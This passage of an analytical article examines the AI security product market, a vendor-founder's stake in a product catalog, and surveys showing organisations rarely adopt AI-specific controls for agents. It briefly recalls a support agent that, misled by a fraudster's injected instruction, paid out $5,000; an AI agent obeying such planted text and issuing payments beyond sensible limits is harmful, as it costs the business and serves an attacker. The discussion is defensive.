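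Pingree's study gives less support to the gaps. He divides the market into six categories. One is "Threat Detection and Response", which includes automatic prevention within milliseconds, and much of that would probably count as Protect or Detect in the catalog. Another is governance, but it includes tools that check how securely a company has set up its AI systems, which Zeltser and Yu put under Identify. So response and governance look much better supplied in his study, partly because he defines the categories differently. None of the six is for recovery, which is consistent with recovery being the catalog's emptiest column, although a study of 15 leading vendors could easily miss a small company with a recovery product.

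Estimates of the market's size also vary by source. Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map* (2025), a directory run by a company that sells AI security, listed 457 vendors in 14 categories as of its October 14, 2026 update. The catalog had just over half as many products in July. Three months of growth might explain some of the difference, but the entry rules probably matter more, because the catalog requires a usable product with public evidence behind it. Like Pingree, Prompt Security defines governance broadly, including software that lists a company's agents and tracks their behaviour.

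### Yu's stake in the market

Yu's company, Knostic, sells the kinds of products the catalog covers. Besides its need-to-know controls, Knostic has a product called Kirin, which governs AI coding agents and the MCP servers they use, according to a wiki page on the company. By the grid's definitions, the need-to-know controls would fall mainly under Runtime AI Data and Kirin under AI Coding and Orchestration Tools, the two most crowded rows. Virginia Business put Knostic's total funding at $19 million in 2025.

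The grid's wording also overlaps with Knostic's. Under Identify, the Runtime AI Data row calls for an inventory of content that language models overshare, and Knostic was founded to solve oversharing. The site names "knowledge-layer access control" among the main types of product for that row, and Knostic calls its own product a "knowledge control layer", as SecurityWeek reported. Yu helped to decide which controls belong in the grid and helps to maintain the list of products that compete with his own, though a specialist in oversharing would naturally include it in the grid.

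Zeltser's market analysis and his two guides for buyers don't mention Knostic, either as a product in the catalog or as Yu's company, so a reader who knows Yu only as the inventor of the matrix could miss the connection. The published counts don't obviously benefit Knostic, since they show dozens of competitors and unmet needs in response and recovery, which are not its main business. Yu's interest in the company matters more for decisions about individual entries, such as whether a rival qualifies for the catalog and whether the rival's protection against oversharing counts as central or secondary.

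## How organisations secure AI in practice

In July 2026, Yu and Zeltser opened a survey on how organisations secure AI. More than 300 people completed it, and Yu and Zeltser published the results on September 22 as the *AI Security Decisions Report*. Respondents most often relied on security tools they already had, and least often on products made for AI.

The anonymous survey had ten questions and took about five minutes. Respondents said which AI assets their organisation regarded as open to attack, which of them had at least one dedicated control (a security measure set up specifically for that asset), who decided how to secure AI, where the controls came from, and which assets worried them most.

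In SANS Institute's launch announcement, *The AI Security Decisions No One Has Benchmarked Yet* (2026), Yu said AI has made it easy to start a company, which leaves practitioners with far more AI security products to evaluate. He hoped to help them "cut through the slop and see the real problems that need solving". Zeltser said he wanted to give security leaders a benchmark. Earlier surveys had measured AI adoption, incidents and written policies, but leaders planning a budget also want to know which assets other organisations protect.

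### Worry and protection

Zeltser reports that existing general-purpose tools were the most common source of controls, followed by the security features that AI and cloud providers build into their services, controls that organisations built themselves, and lastly AI security products. The order surprised him, given how many AI security products are on sale. His article gives rankings and rough fractions, and the full report has the underlying figures.

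Dedicated controls were rarest for the three assets agents depend on: the orchestration software that connects a model to its tools, the runtime data the agent reads, and the identity it acts under. Zeltser suggests that organisations in a hurry to deploy agents used their existing tools, perhaps extending them to AI assets that resemble what those tools already protect, such as code and infrastructure. Yet respondents most often named runtime AI data and agent identities as their biggest worries.

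The rankings describe the whole group, so they don't quite show that security teams know where they are exposed and haven't acted. The people who worry about agent identities may be the ones who already have controls for them and have seen what can go wrong.

More respondents reported having AI-generated code than any other AI asset, and fewer than half of their organisations had a dedicated control for it, but almost nobody named it as their main worry. Zeltser thinks respondents either trust their existing code scanners or haven't thought much about it. If the scanners are enough, AI-generated code may not need its own row in the AI Defense Matrix.

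The best argument for keeping the row is that employees who aren't developers now write programs by describing what they want to an AI tool. They often do this outside the company's process for checking code, so its scanners miss any flaws in these programs. Zeltser advises companies to find out how much code comes from outside the engineering department and where it runs. They can then build checks for unsafe packages and exposed passwords into the tools those employees use.

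### Who is accountable

The chief information security officer (CISO) or another central security leader was most often accountable for AI security decisions, though at fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation hadn't decided who was accountable.

Respondents with no settled accountability were about twice as likely as those with an accountable CISO to report no dedicated control for any AI asset. Zeltser takes this as a sign that many of these organisations haven't made a deliberate decision about securing AI. But only about 40 of some 300 respondents had no settled accountability, and low AI use is another plausible explanation. A company that hardly uses AI has little reason to appoint an owner or add controls, so both would be missing even if neither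 affected the other.

Zeltser recommends choosing the most important cells in the grid and giving each an owner. This takes little effort, so it is reasonable advice even with little evidence that it works. In the earlier example of the support agent that paid a fraudster $5,000, an owner of the agent's account might have asked why it could refund any amount.

### Who answered

Anyone whose job included securing AI could take part. Zeltser asked readers of *Benchmark Your AI Security Decisions* and the SANS blog to pass the survey to a colleague responsible for AI security. People who follow Zeltser or SANS and volunteer for the survey probably pay more attention to AI security than most. If so, dedicated controls are even rarer elsewhere. Two respondents could also work for the same company, and some may not know what other teams have in place.

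Three surveys with different samples give a rough check:

- Pentera (2026), a company that sells security testing, commissioned the closest match, a survey of 300 senior security executives at US companies with at least 3,000 employees. A research firm recruited them from a business panel in December 2025.
- For BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026), the consulting firm and its partner GLG surveyed 302 security leaders in March 2026, although the question about AI controls has only 70 answers.
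- DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official study by the UK's technology ministry, has a representative sample of 2,112 businesses, most of them far smaller than Pentera's.

| Survey | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pentera | Use existing tools that aren't specific to AI | 75% |
| Pentera | Have security tools dedicated to AI | 11% |
| BCG | Use guardrails for agent actions | 17% |
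| BCG | Use prompt-injection detection | 16% |
| BCG | Govern non-human identities | 13% |
| DSIT | Have any security practices for AI risks, among businesses using, adopting or considering AI | 24% |

All three fit Yu and Zeltser's main finding that AI-specific measures are uncommon. Pentera's result supports it most directly, because its respondents also chose between existing tools and dedicated ones, and they weren't drawn from Zeltser's or SANS's readers.

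The individual percentages are less reliable. In Pentera's survey, 75% of executives said they used existing tools and 33% said they had no technical controls for AI, so at least 8% must have chosen both answers. BCG's 16% is about 11 people, so chance alone could easily have moved it by several points. BCG's figures therefore can't confirm Yu and Zeltser's ranking of the assets, and Pentera and DSIT didn't ask about each asset separately.

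Pentera's survey results on ownership look very different, with 56% of respondents saying several teams shared responsibility for securing AI and only 20% saying the security team alone was responsible. But Pentera asked who owns the security of AI systems, while Yu and Zeltser asked who is primarily accountable for the decisions. Both results could be right, because a CISO can be accountable for a decision that several teams carry out.

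### A gap in adoption

Organisations can lack a security control because nobody sells it (a gap in supply) or because they don't use what is on sale (a gap in adoption). The shortage of products under Respond and Recover is a gap in supply, at least where ordinary tools can't do the work. The shortage of dedicated controls for agents is mainly a gap in adoption, since the three assets least likely to have them are also the three with the most coverage claims in the catalog.

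The survey's wording strengthens this conclusion, because an asset counted if it had even one dedicated control of any kind. A single prompt filter would be enough for runtime AI data, and the catalog has more than a hundred products that cover that row, so a lack of products is unlikely to explain why an organisation has no control there.

Under the same wording, a company with a prompt filter but no way to recover from an attack counts as having a control, just like a company that has covered all six functions. The survey therefore can't show how many organisations need the response and recovery products that are missing from the market.

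Organisations can also adopt controls without buying anything. A refund limit on the support agent's account would be a dedicated control, and the company could set it in software it already owns. A formal process for governing AI was the most common of the ten AI controls BCG asked about, with 41% of respondents using one, although the catalog has few products for it.

An asset without a dedicated control may still have some protection. If a company's identity system makes every password expire after a month, that rule covers the AI agents' passwords too. Software that stops employees from emailing confidential files may also stop them from pasting the text into a chatbot. A dedicated control can also fail. The company with the support agent could truthfully have reported that it had a dedicated control for runtime AI data, because its email filter counts as one, but the filter missed the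 fraudster's instruction.

The evidence that more controls reduce harm is weak. BCG reports that practitioners using at least seven AI controls were less likely to have had significant harm from AI-related threats than those using three or fewer. But the groups had only 18 and 26 members, and a company that runs seven AI controls probably has better security in general, which could explain the difference.

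### Why organisations hold back

Possible reasons for the gap include cost, existing tools that are good enough, immature products and unsettled ownership. The topics that Yu and Zeltser announced for their survey cover what organisations protect, who decides and where controls come from, but not why a control is missing. Pentera did ask executives for their two biggest barriers to securing AI:

| Barrier | Share naming it |
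|---|---|
| Lack of expertise within the company | 50% |
| Poor visibility of where the company uses AI | 48% |
| Lack of dedicated security tools | 36% |
| Unclear methods for testing AI security | 30% |
| Limited budget | 17% |

Cost looks like the weakest explanation, at least for large companies. Few of the executives Pentera surveyed named it, and BCG found that over 80% of its respondents were still increasing their security budgets into 2027. Small firms might answer differently. Cost could still matter indirectly. Only 1% of the companies in Pentera's survey had a separate budget for AI security, and 78% paid for it from broader security budgets, so a new AI security product has to compete with everything else the security team wants to buy.

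Respondents seem to think existing tools are good enough for AI-generated code, and they may well be right. These tools seem less likely to be good enough for runtime data and agent identities, which worry respondents most. Of the executives Pentera surveyed, 55% said their AI systems had the same level of controls as the rest of their technology, while 44% said AI security was behind.

Buyers of AI security products may be interested but unconvinced. In Pentera's survey, 64% of respondents were evaluating AI security tools, nearly six times the share that had them. In BCG's, 34% were piloting guardrails for agents, twice the share that used them. Buyers also have reasons to wait while larger companies are still acquiring the vendors. But large organisations are slow to buy any security product, so these figures would look much the same even if the products were excellent.

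The 36% who named a lack of dedicated tools aren't proof of a gap in supply either. An executive could choose that answer because nobody sells a suitable product, but also because the products on sale are poor or the company hasn't bought one yet.

Unsettled ownership of AI security could explain why some organisations have no dedicated controls. It is a weaker explanation for why agents lag behind other assets, because a company with no one in charge of AI security would probably neglect its models and training data too. Unsettled ownership may affect agents more because securing them takes several teams, but that can't be tested with either Yu and Zeltser's published findings or Pentera's.

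Poor visibility explains the lag more directly. Two-thirds of the executives Pentera surveyed said they had only limited knowledge of how many AI systems their company used, and none claimed to know about all of them. Employees can set up agents without telling the security team, which then can't narrow the permissions of accounts it doesn't know exist.

The data therefore rules out a shortage of products as the main reason for the missing agent controls, and makes cost a less likely reason at large companies. It can't show whether the main reason is immature products, slow purchasing or a lack of expertise, and these may reinforce each other. A team without the expertise to test guardrails will struggle to tell good ones from bad, and may keep using the tools it knows. Zeltser tells vendors to be ready to explain what their product adds to those tools.
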